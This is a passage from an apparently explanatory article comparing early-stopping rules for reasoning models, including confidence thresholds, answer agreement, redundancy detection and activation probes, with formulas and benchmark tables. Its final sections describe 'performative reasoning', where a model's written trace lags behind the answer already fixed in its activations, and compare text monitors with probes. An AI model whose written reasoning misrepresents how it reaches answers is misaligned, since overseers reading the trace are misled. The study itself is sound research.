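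DEER has no way to give up on a trace that stays uncertain. This can be expensive, because wrong traces tend to be long. Qwen3-4B's correct traces on AIME averaged 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. Hosseini and colleagues therefore developed CoDE-Stop, which ends a trace either when confidence is high or when it has been low and unstable for too long. The threshold for high confidence starts at 0.90 and rises to 0.95 by the second step. For the other condition, the rule keeps a running score:

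D = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 if 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55, and 0 otherwise

Here cᵢ is the confidence at step i, and 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is what the confidence would be at the next step if it kept changing by the same amount. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 gives 0.40, which adds to the score, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 gives 0.80, which does not. The weight wᵢ is 1 + log(T/Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is the position of the step and T is the current length of the trace. At token 8,000, a warning from token 1,000 counts about three times as much as a new one. Early warnings get more weight because they were better at separating correct from incorrect traces.

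Across four models, CoDE-Stop used 4% to 9% fewer tokens than DEER, but its average accuracy was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower, so the two rules are hard to rank at these settings. Ending DEER's traces after 40 steps also reduced the tokens used on wrong traces, though CoDE-Stop reduced them further at the same accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues chose the limit on D using 40 contest problems and then scaled it by each benchmark's average trace length. A public service that receives a mixture of questions would have no such average for a given question.

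A model can also state whether its reasoning is sufficient. DTSR, a rule from Xiang and colleagues, uses a separate prompt to show the model the question and its unfinished trace and ask for a sufficiency score from 0 to 100. It runs this check when the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", with at least 64 tokens between checks, and ends the trace if the score is 100. With DTSR, three Qwen3 models generated 29% to 35% fewer tokens, and their accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. DEER lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points in the same tests. DTSR doesn't need a short trial answer, so it also suits programming and open-ended questions. On LiveCodeBench, it cut length by more than half with a small loss of accuracy.

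The separate prompt seems to matter. When Xiang and colleagues had the model rate its reasoning within the trace instead, length on MATH-500 rose substantially, from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.2%, a difference of only four questions.

Kim and colleagues ask the model for its confidence within the trace. At each "Wait", the model chooses one of ten labels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", and the trace ends if it chooses the highest. Three 32-billion-parameter models wrote 19% to 24% fewer tokens, and their average accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points. However, the labels form an uneven scale. Lowering the threshold from the second-highest label to the third-highest had little effect, because most ratings were already near the top. DTSR has a similar limitation, since its accuracy fell significantly when it accepted low scores. Kim and colleagues'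 labels had a correlation of only 0.33 with a confidence measure based on token probabilities, so the two signals contain partly different information.

### Confident but wrong

A trial answer can be wrong even when the model gives it a high probability. If the model has just derived a wrong value, prompting it for the final answer encourages it to repeat that value, which can have a high probability even if the derivation was poor. Hosseini and colleagues found that average confidence rises over time in incorrect traces as well as correct ones. Exiting early with a wrong answer lowers accuracy only if full reasoning would have corrected it, but this happens often enough to matter on hard problems.

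Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, tested a rule that relied on confidence at a single step. On four sets of hard mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output reached 44% accuracy with this rule, compared with 55% for full reasoning. The size of the loss depends heavily on how the rule is set up. DEER also judges one trial answer at a time, but in the paper's main results for the same model and problem sets it averaged 51.4%, compared with 55.4% for full reasoning.

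Several groups, including Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *GLOBE*, have rerun DEER to compare it with their own methods. The table shows some of their averages. Each group used its own set of benchmarks, so scores from different groups are not directly comparable.

| Test by | Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 79.6% | 38% |
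| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 83.0% | 24% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 76.3% | 26% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 78.8% | 31% |
| Kim and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.8% | 68.2% | 18% |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 82.4% | 81.1% | 27% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | 77.7% | 75.2% | 24% |

DEER saved tokens in every case but lost accuracy in all but one, a less favourable result than originally reported. The researchers were testing competing methods and had little reason to find the best settings for DEER, so the measured losses may be somewhat too high. Even so, they agree that Qwen3 models lose accuracy. Xiang and colleagues tested the two conditions of DEER's Qwen3 version separately on MATH-500. Stopping on confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy. Stopping whenever the model wrote the end-of-thinking marker after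 its trial answer, regardless of confidence, worked better.

Easier problems are also affected. On GSM8K, Gemma-4-12B's accuracy fell from 94.3% with full reasoning to 88.6% with DEER, and its average output rose from 1,382 to 1,414 tokens. Peng and colleagues point out that DEER can stop only at a word such as "Wait", and a model may not write one when its answer is ready.

Their own rule, GLOBE, uses confidence only early in a trace. They turn each segment of reasoning into a vector that represents its meaning and count how often the path through these vectors turns back on itself. In a test with questions that required the model to call software tools, 42.5% of trial answers were both confident and correct after four reversals, but only 17.4% after six. Some of this decline may occur because traces with many reversals tend to come from harder questions. GLOBE stops prompting the model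 for trial answers after four reversals. From the eighth reversal onwards, it ends the trace if the path has made little overall progress for its length. Over two models and five benchmarks, GLOBE scored 80.6% with 49.7% fewer tokens than full reasoning, which scored 80.0%.

### Combining evidence from several steps

Li and colleagues address overconfidence by requiring an answer to be both confident and persistent. Their rule, TRACE, looks at the last k trial answers and gives each different answer a a score:

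S(a) = α × (share of the k trial answers equal to a) + (1 − α) × (average confidence when the answer was a)

Confidence here is based on entropy, so it is high when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each position. Reasoning stops when the highest confidence score passes a threshold.

Suppose k is 4, α is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8. A wrong answer that appears once with a confidence of 0.97 scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.61, so the model continues. DEER, with a threshold of 0.95, would have stopped if its own measure gave the same value. An answer that appears three times with an average confidence of 0.94 scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.845, so the model stops. Two appearances are never enough with these settings, because the score would be only 0.75 even with perfect confidence.

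The extra protection delays the exit. In the ages problem from earlier, the wrong answer 99 appeared at only the first two checkpoints, so TRACE would not have accepted it. The correct answer, 109, appeared at 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens, so TRACE could not have stopped before 1,024, almost the end of the trace. Checking more often would shorten the delay, but it would also make a temporary wrong answer more likely to appear three times.

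The results for three open-weight models, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, show that the delay need not reduce the overall saving:

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Accuracy, TRACE | Tokens saved, DEER | Tokens saved, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 76.3% | 79.3% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 73.4% | 75.7% | 21% | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.7% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 16% | 21% |

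TRACE avoided about two thirds of DEER's accuracy loss and saved slightly more tokens. One reason may be that TRACE can stop when an answer recurs, even if the model's confidence in it is never high enough for DEER to stop. The benefit was greatest on hard problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 64.7% with full reasoning, 52.7% with DEER and 61.5% with TRACE. On MATH-500, the three scores were within a point of one another. TRACE still lost 1.2 to 1.5 points on average, since a model can repeat a wrong answer with high confidence for several steps before correcting it.

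## Stopping when successive trial answers agree

TRACE combines agreement between trial answers with confidence, but a stopping rule can also use agreement alone. The model gives trial answers at regular intervals, and the trace ends once the last k are identical. This rule needs only the text of the trial answers, not their token probabilities. It assumes that once the answer has stopped changing, the rest of the trace is probably just checking, which is true much more often for easy questions than for hard mathematics.

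### Two versions of the rule

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built the rule into Dynasor, a system for serving reasoning models. Every 64 tokens or so, Dynasor takes a trial answer with a prompt that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". Certaindex, their measure of certainty, is the share of the last w trial answers that match the newest one:

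C = (number of the last w trial answers equal to the newest) / w

The trace ends when C reaches a threshold. If w is 5 and the trial answers are 112, 109, 109, 109 and 109, C is 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would end the trace there, while a threshold of 1 would require another 109. Dynasor ignores trial answers that come with words such as "wait" or "hmm", because Fu and colleagues found that models write these words when unsure.

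Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, take a trial answer after every sentence of reasoning and stop when ten in a row are identical. To support this rule, they measure the answer convergence ratio, the share of the trace's sentences that the model needs before its answer stops changing for good. If the answer settles at the seventh of ten sentences, the ratio is 0.7. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the most common ratio was near 0 on Natural Questions, a set of factual search queries, about 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. Less of the trace could therefore be cut on harder questions.

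Nobody can calculate this ratio until the trace is complete, so ten identical answers may still come just before a change.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for stopping anyway. The first is that models overthink, which they call self-doubt. On the AMC 2023 contest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens, although it could give the correct answer after a median of 830. The second is a proof that if the model's output probabilities eventually stop changing, a long enough run of stable answers shows that they have done so. But the necessary length depends on a constant that an operator cannot determine from an unfinished trace, so the proof doesn't establish whether three, ten or thirty identical answers are enough.

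Hao AI Lab, the research group behind Dynasor, reports that three R1-Distill-Qwen models used 11% to 29% fewer tokens on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 than with static budgets, at the same accuracy. The group varied both the interval between checkpoints and the number of matching answers, so the results show that the rule can beat a static budget but don't identify one setting that works for every model and task.

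Liu and Wang kept one setting throughout, and its effect depended heavily on the task. These are their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, ten identical answers | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
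| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

The gain on Natural Questions plausibly comes from stopping before the model abandons a correct answer. Asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the model first suggested Moira Kelly, which is correct, and then switched to Julie Kavner. On AIME, the rule ended traces after an average of 1,522 tokens, compared with 8,472 for full reasoning. Ten sentences can take up only a few hundred tokens, which is not long for a contest problem. For this rule, the "little or no accuracy drop" described in the paper's abstract is true only of Natural Questions. On GSM8K, the loss ranged from zero to 9.4 points across five models. Liu and Wang acknowledge that a stable answer may be wrong, especially on harder tasks.

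### Repeated readings are not independent votes

Agreement is much better evidence in a method called self-consistency, which has the model work through the same question several times from the beginning and takes the most common answer. A slip in one trace doesn't affect the others. If each trace is correct 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five traces will be correct about 84% of the time.

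Five trial answers from a single trace don't have this protection. The model writes each one after reading a slightly longer part of the same trace, so an early mistake can affect all five. If they always agreed, five would be no more reliable than one. Separately sampled traces also share some errors because they come from the same model, so voting helps less in practice than in the example, but one trace can still be right where another is wrong.

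Fu and colleagues also use Certaindex with sampled traces, where it has a different formula. They group n answers by value, with nᵢ answers in group i:

Certaindex = 1 − H / log n, where H = −Σ (nᵢ/n) log(nᵢ/n)

The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. If eight of ten traces give one answer and two give another, it is 0.78. The operator stops sampling new traces when the score is high. Stopping this way saved 9% to 52% of tokens with self-consistency and two search methods, without lowering accuracy. Evidence against the rule for a single trace does not apply to this version.

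### A preregistered test of 3,520 rules

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested whether any version of the single-trace rule could save tokens while losing little accuracy. They generated complete traces and then took trial answers from copies, so they could replay every rule on the same reasoning. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B three times each on problems from MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, which gave 18 combinations of model, benchmark and run. Unlike Fu and colleagues, they included the tokens in trial answers in their token counts.

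The rules looked at between 1 and 30 recent trial answers and required 60%, 80% or all of them to agree. They also differed in how often they checked, how long a trace had to be before it could stop, and whether they ignored hedged or malformed answers. Every combination of these settings gave 3,520 rules. Mo and colleagues recorded the rules and three acceptance gates in a protocol file before the evaluation, though not with an outside registry. To pass a gate, a rule had to meet all three of its conditions on a set of development problems:

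| Gate | Largest accuracy loss | Smallest token saving | Combinations in which the rule must save tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

None of the 3,520 rules passed any gate, even when the tokens used for trial answers were not counted. Only 40 kept the accuracy loss within 1.0 point, and the best of these saved 0.2% of tokens. The smallest accuracy loss was 2.66 points for saving 10% of tokens, 6.17 for 20%, and 11.8 for 30%.

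The exact count of zero depends partly on how Mo and colleagues averaged the results. They gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight, although the development set had 100 problems from MATH-500, eight from AMC and only six from AIME. One extra wrong answer in a single AIME run therefore lowered the overall average by 0.93 points, almost as much as the conservative gate allowed. When they weighted all problems equally, 634 rules stayed within 1.0 point, and the best of them saved 9.1%, just under the required 10%.

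A setting that works on one set of problems may fail on another. On the training problems, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of these also passed it on the test problems. Results from those two sets alone would have suggested that many rules work. With the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was not used to choose the rules, a few rules passed the two looser gates, so it would be too strong to conclude that no rule works. The test does show that agreement by itself saves little when the limit on lost accuracy is strict.

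The comparison with DEER is harder to dismiss. Mo and colleagues ran a version of DEER that returns the trial answer itself on the same traces, with 14 confidence thresholds instead of 3,520 rules. It passed all three gates:

| DEER's confidence threshold | Accuracy loss (points) | Tokens saved | Gate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.33 | 28.2% | Conservative |
| 0.99 | 1.03 | 29.6% | Balanced |
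| 0.97 | 2.75 | 31.9% | Token-efficient |
| 0.95 | 5.87 | 34.8% | None |

DEER also passed on the test problems and with two models that Mo and colleagues had held back. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it saved 32.4% of tokens and raised accuracy by 0.24 points. The last row of the table uses the 0.95 threshold that Yang and colleagues recommended, so the loss there may explain some of the losses in other groups' tests of DEER. For these models and problems, raising the threshold to 0.995 avoided nearly all of the loss and reduced the saving by less than seven points.

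Mo and colleagues also tested Dynasor's rule at its released default setting, which stops after three identical answers without hedging. It ended nearly every trace, saved 77% to 90% of tokens and lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy. The most cautious released setting, which requires eight identical answers, still lost 17 to 32 points, depending on the problem set.

### Answers that repeat before they settle

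Problem 68 of MATH-500 shows how the rule fails. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the trial answer 37 ten times in a row. A rule that requires three identical answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37. When the model continued, it reached the correct answer, 46.

A longer window would have avoided stopping during that run of ten, but some runs are much longer. In problem 320, which asks for a cosine, the same model answered 0 at its first 27 checkpoints, from token 64 to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace that ended with the correct answer, −24/25. Another problem asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. From token 384 to token 1,600, every trial answer was the letter D, although the question has no lettered options. The model seems to have filled the answer box with something that looked like an answer while it was still working on the problem.

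To see how common such forced answers are, Mo and colleagues asked for a trial answer at the same point with both their own short prompt and Dynasor's. The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Their accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points over all 46,360 points, so the disagreement was not simply due to one prompt being worse. If the model had already settled on a wrong value, both prompts should usually have produced it. The early disagreement therefore suggests that many trial answers depend on the wording of the prompt.

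Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which trial answers agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on that value in 24.6% of the cases and had not yet settled on any answer in 56.7%. The other 18.7% were formatting errors, such as the letter D. All the cases came from one model on one benchmark. The window was also short, and unsettled answers are probably less common with rules that wait longer.

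Waiting longer helps, but it uses up most of the saving. The next table uses all 3,420 traces from the two main models. Each rule requires all the answers in its window to agree, checks every 128 tokens and cannot stop before token 512.

| Identical answers required | Stops on an answer that the model later changed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
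| 8 | 13.7% | 43.6% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

When stopping required twelve identical trial answers in a row, 216 stops returned an answer that the model would have changed had it kept reasoning. Full reasoning would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 16. In the other 45, it would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

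The ratio of 155 right answers lost to 16 wrong ones rescued exaggerates the harm of stopping early. About 93% of the complete traces ended correctly, so there were many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to rescue. The count also excludes traces that hit the token limit. If those are counted as wrong, rescues rise from 16 to 57, and the net loss is 98 answers in 3,420 traces, or about 2.9 points, for a saving of 32%. This loss is much smaller than the 11.8 points in the gate test because most of these traces come from MATH-500, where early stopping is less risky than on AIME.

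### Wrong exits and lost answers

DEER's success in this test seems to conflict with an audit published four months earlier. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) took complete traces from five models on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA-Diamond and OlympiadBench, and found the first step at which each signal would have stopped the model. The trial answer at that step was wrong 44% of the time when the signal was a confidence threshold of 0.95, and 64% of the time when it was three identical answers. If 44% of confidence-based exits give a wrong answer, it is hard to see how DEER could lose only a third of a point.

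Part of the explanation is that not every wrong exit lowers accuracy. Min and colleagues found that full reasoning would have corrected only 42% of the wrong exits based on confidence and 55% of those based on agreement. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate for every 100 exits:

| Signal | Wrong exits | Wrong exits that full reasoning would have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.95 | 44 | about 19 |
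| Three identical answers | 64 | about 35 |

Nineteen lost answers per 100 exits is still far more than DEER lost in the September test. The benchmarks account for some of the difference. Exits based on confidence were wrong 28% of the time on MATH-500, but 53% on OlympiadBench and 61% on AIME 2025, neither of which Mo and colleagues used. The threshold also matters because DEER passed the gates only at 0.97 or higher.

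The two studies also read the signals at different points. Min and colleagues took a trial answer after every step of about a paragraph, whereas DEER checks only when the model writes a word such as "Wait". In the September test, DEER typically had 10 chances to stop per trace, compared with 54 for a rule that checked every 64 tokens, so it had fewer chances to accept a wrong answer. When Min and colleagues ran DEER as designed, its average accuracy over the five models was only about 0.6 points below full reasoning. The 44% figure therefore describes confidence read at every step with a fairly low threshold, not DEER's own error rate.

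Mo and colleagues tested all four combinations of signal and reading position to separate the effects of the two. In the table, "own checkpoints" means the fixed intervals and triggered checks from their main test.

| Signal | Where the rule reads it | Largest saving with a loss of at most 1 point | Accuracy change when saving at least 10% | Accuracy change when saving at least 20% | Gates passed |
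|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Own checkpoints | 0.2% | −2.7 | −6.2 | 0 of 3 |
| Agreement | DEER's checkpoints | 3.9% | −3.8 | −10.2 | 0 of 3 |
| Confidence | Own checkpoints | 13.9% | +0.7 | −3.1 | 0 of 3 |
| Confidence | DEER's checkpoints | 28.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 | 3 of 3 |

Stopping on confidence saves much only with good checkpoints. At Mo and colleagues' checkpoints it failed every gate, though it nearly passed the conservative one. This fits the audit, in which frequent readings led to many wrong exits. Stopping on agreement did badly at both sets of checkpoints, and a saving of 10% or 20% reduced accuracy more at DEER's checkpoints than at Mo and colleagues'. The choice of signal therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, while the choice of checkpoints strongly affects the saving, partly because DEER takes far fewer trial answers.

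Both studies find that confidence is a better stopping signal than agreement between answers, and that changing the threshold doesn't make agreement work well. Min and colleagues varied the number of identical answers required to stop from one to eight on OlympiadBench and GPQA-Diamond and found no setting that was both safe and efficient.

### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues concluded that a stopping rule should look at the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, PUMA, allows agreement to count only after the model has begun to repeat itself. It works as follows:

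1. PUMA divides the trace into steps of roughly a paragraph.
2. A small embedding model turns each step into a vector. If the similarity between a step and the one before it is above 0.35, PUMA flags the step as redundant.
3. At a flagged step, PUMA takes a trial answer, which must have a confidence above 0.98.
4. The model continues until the next flagged step, where PUMA takes a second trial answer. The trace ends if this answer is the same and its confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03.

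For example, the trial answer at one flagged step might be 109, with a confidence of 0.99. The trace then ends at the next flagged step if the answer is still 109 and its confidence is at least 0.96. If the second answer is 112, the model continues reasoning.

PUMA also has a fallback for traces that keep producing redundant steps. After 50 steps, it can end such a trace if an earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8. Full reasoning would also have given a wrong answer for most of the traces it ended this way, so the fallback mainly saves tokens on problems the model cannot solve.

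Ordinary text similarity is not enough to detect redundant steps, because two steps can concern the same quantity even when the second makes progress. Min and colleagues therefore trained the embedding model on about 700,000 examples of new and redundant steps, many of them written or labelled by other language models. Without this training, PUMA saved more tokens, but average accuracy on two models fell about 3 points below full reasoning. The trained detector still wrongly flagged 6.4% of new steps as redundant, or about three in a trace with 45 new steps, so the checks on the answer remain necessary.

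The next table compares PUMA with three other rules in Min and colleagues' tests. Each cell gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks, with the share of tokens saved in brackets. A negative saving means the rule used more tokens than full reasoning.

| Model | Full reasoning | Liu and Wang's rule | Dynasor | DEER | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 35.1% (82%) | 45.9% (37%) | 57.9% (22%) | 60.2% (36%) |
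| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.7% | 33.9% (83%) | 63.6% (9%) | 66.8% (12%) | 64.6% (25%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2% | 31.4% (86%) | 63.6% (−2%) | 67.6% (9%) | 69.7% (22%) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3% | 21.9% (84%) | 58.3% (−5%) | 61.2% (−31%) | 64.7% (20%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7% | 23.2% (91%) | 79.7% (3%) | 81.3% (22%) | 82.5% (28%) |

PUMA saved 26% of tokens on average and seems to have raised accuracy slightly, but the gain comes from weighting all benchmarks equally, regardless of size. If all 1,433 questions count equally, PUMA's accuracy is about 0.4 points below full reasoning on average. For the 7B model, a reported gain of 2.2 points becomes a loss of 0.8, because PUMA got about 13 more OlympiadBench problems wrong than full reasoning did. These losses are still small compared with the saving.

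Dynasor lost at most 12 points here, far less than the 56 to 70 points it lost in the September test, so the two groups probably ran it with very different settings. It also saved less than 10% of tokens on four of the five models.

PUMA also shortened response time. On four mathematics and olympiad benchmarks, the 7B model ran 1.40 times as fast with PUMA as with full reasoning, and the 14B model 1.28 times as fast. DEER was slower than full reasoning with both models. PUMA's token savings varied by task, and on GPQA-Diamond the 7B model used only 4% fewer tokens. Min and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for LiveCodeBench, where PUMA then reduced tokens by 18% to 19% for two models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

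They also removed parts of PUMA one at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows the change in average accuracy compared with the complete method.

| Part removed | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy detector | −4.1 points | −3.9 points |
| Agreement check | −2.9 points | −2.6 points |
| Confidence check | −6.5 points | −9.9 points |

Without the detector, PUMA also took three to four times as many trial answers. The agreement check made the smallest difference of the three, but PUMA still lost nearly 3 points without it. Agreement can therefore help reject a bad exit that other signals propose, even though it is a poor reason to stop by itself.

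## Stopping on what the model's activations reveal

PUMA and DEER have to interrupt a trace for a trial answer before they can decide whether to end it. An activation probe needs no interruption, because it reads numbers that the model computes anyway. For every token, each layer of the model produces a vector of activations, also called hidden states, which the model uses to choose the next token. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vector typically has 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

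p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the vector of activations, w the weights and b a constant. Suppose h is (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), w is (1, −2, 1) and b is −0.5. The sum is then 2.2 and p is 0.90, so a rule with a threshold of 0.85 would stop the trace.

To find the probe's weights, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at many points and label each point, for example by whether stopping there would have given the right answer. They only need to do this once. A check with a simple probe then takes a few thousand multiplications, while generating one more token takes billions, so a probe can run after every sentence or even every token. Compared with generating trial answers, probing saves the most computation on programming tasks, where those answers are long, and very little on multiple-choice questions. Nguyen and colleagues' survey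 also distinguishes checks that use only the existing trace from checks that require temporary text.

### Recognising a correct answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether activations indicate that an answer midway through a trace is correct. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each chunk and compare it with the true one. Their probe read the last layer's activations at the end of each chunk. They also tried larger classifiers, but many of the probes they selected used only the simple formula above.

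With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH problems, the probe scored a correct answer above a wrong one 84% of the time. Its 79% accuracy is less informative, because calling every intermediate answer correct would have been right about 77% of the time. A probe on a Llama model of the same size that had not been trained on long reasoning did much worse.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. Accuracy with full reasoning was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two questions in 500. A threshold of 0.90 cut tokens by 19% with no change in accuracy. At a similar length, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers.

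These figures come from one model and one benchmark, and the researchers replayed the rule on finished traces in which Gemini had already marked where each answer was. A live system would have to detect the answers itself or use a probe that works at any point in the trace.

### Reading the final answer from DeepSeek-R1

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer, whether or not it was correct. They studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions were multiple-choice with four options, and came from GPQA-Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU, a broad question set that mostly requires recall.

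At each point in a trace, they compared three ways to predict the final answer:

- An activation probe read the model's internal state.
- A forced answer, their name for a trial answer, showed which option the model would choose if stopped there.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and reported which option the model had committed to, or "N/A" if it had not committed.

A linear probe on a single token's activations predicted R1's final answer on MMLU with an accuracy of 31.85%, averaged over positions in the reasoning traces, barely above the chance level of about 28%. The model may settle on option B at one token and then write "let me check", and the activations for those words need not encode B. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes had an easier task, because they read the activations just after the model had written an answer and predicted only whether it was correct.

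An attention probe can look back over the whole trace. It gives each token a relevance score and takes a weighted average of the activations, with these weights:

weight of token j = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σ exp(q · hₖ)

The vector q is learned, and the sum runs over all tokens so far. If four tokens have relevance scores of 0, 0, 3 and 0, the third gets 87% of the weight. After 20 more tokens with a score of 0, it would still have 47%, so the probe loses its information gradually instead of all at once at the next token. This probe predicted R1's final answer 87.98% of the time.

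A probe this flexible might compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, since even a powerful classifier trained on random labels would fail on new questions. The probe's simple structure is a better reason to think that the model's activations already contain most of the answer.

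### Performative reasoning

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted R1's final choice well from the start of the trace, while the text monitor matched them only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were working out the answer when its activations already indicate a confident choice. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had given option B a probability over 90% since the end of the question.

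To measure performativity, they took how fast the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace and subtracted how fast the probe's rose. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% and the monitor's from 45% to 95%, the performativity rate is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

| Model and benchmark | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
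| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for R1. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the written reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer. The contrast is smaller for GPT-OSS, and its rate on GPQA-Diamond is well above zero.

The measure has two weaknesses. It does not count a constant lead, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would produce a rate of zero. The monitor was also instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which delays its predictions and probably raises the rate on both benchmarks. The instructions were the same for both, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between R1's rates on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

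Larger models held the answer earlier. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output:

| Model size (parameters) | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, averaged over the trace | 55.4% | 64.5% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 88.0% |

For the 1.5B model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half, probably because a large model can recall answers that a small one has to work out. But on the 14B and 32B models, the probe's accuracy varied erratically from layer to layer, so some of the differences may come from training the probes.

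### Using the probe to end R1's reasoning

Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace when the probe's confidence in one option first passed a threshold, and took that option as the answer. Their abstract gives larger savings for MMLU and smaller ones for GPQA-Diamond than the settings they describe in the results section:

| Benchmark | Threshold | Full accuracy kept | Tokens saved | Tokens saved, according to the abstract |
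|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 95% | 97% | 68% | up to 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 97% | 50% | up to 30% |

The abstract describes accuracy as similar but gives no thresholds. Different thresholds could explain the gap, so the results section is the better guide. Keeping 97% of performance also means accuracy fell. If R1 answered 90% of questions correctly with full reasoning, 97% of that would be 87.3%, a loss of 2.7 points. The GPQA-Diamond test had only 157 questions, so the loss there is fewer than five correct answers, which is hard to measure precisely.

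Because the two thresholds differ, an operator who receives a mixture of questions would have to choose one without knowing which benchmark each question resembled. An MMLU question about what a line of code would print in Python 3 shows the danger of choosing too low a threshold. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer for Python 2 before the model identified the difference between versions at step 38 and switched answers. A threshold of 90% could have ended the trace on the answer the model later rejected.

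The method doesn't carry over directly to free-form answers, because the probe chooses among four options and a mathematics problem whose answer could be any number has no such list. For these problems, a probe can still predict something with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the model has finished, and leave the model to write the answer.

### What the probe should predict

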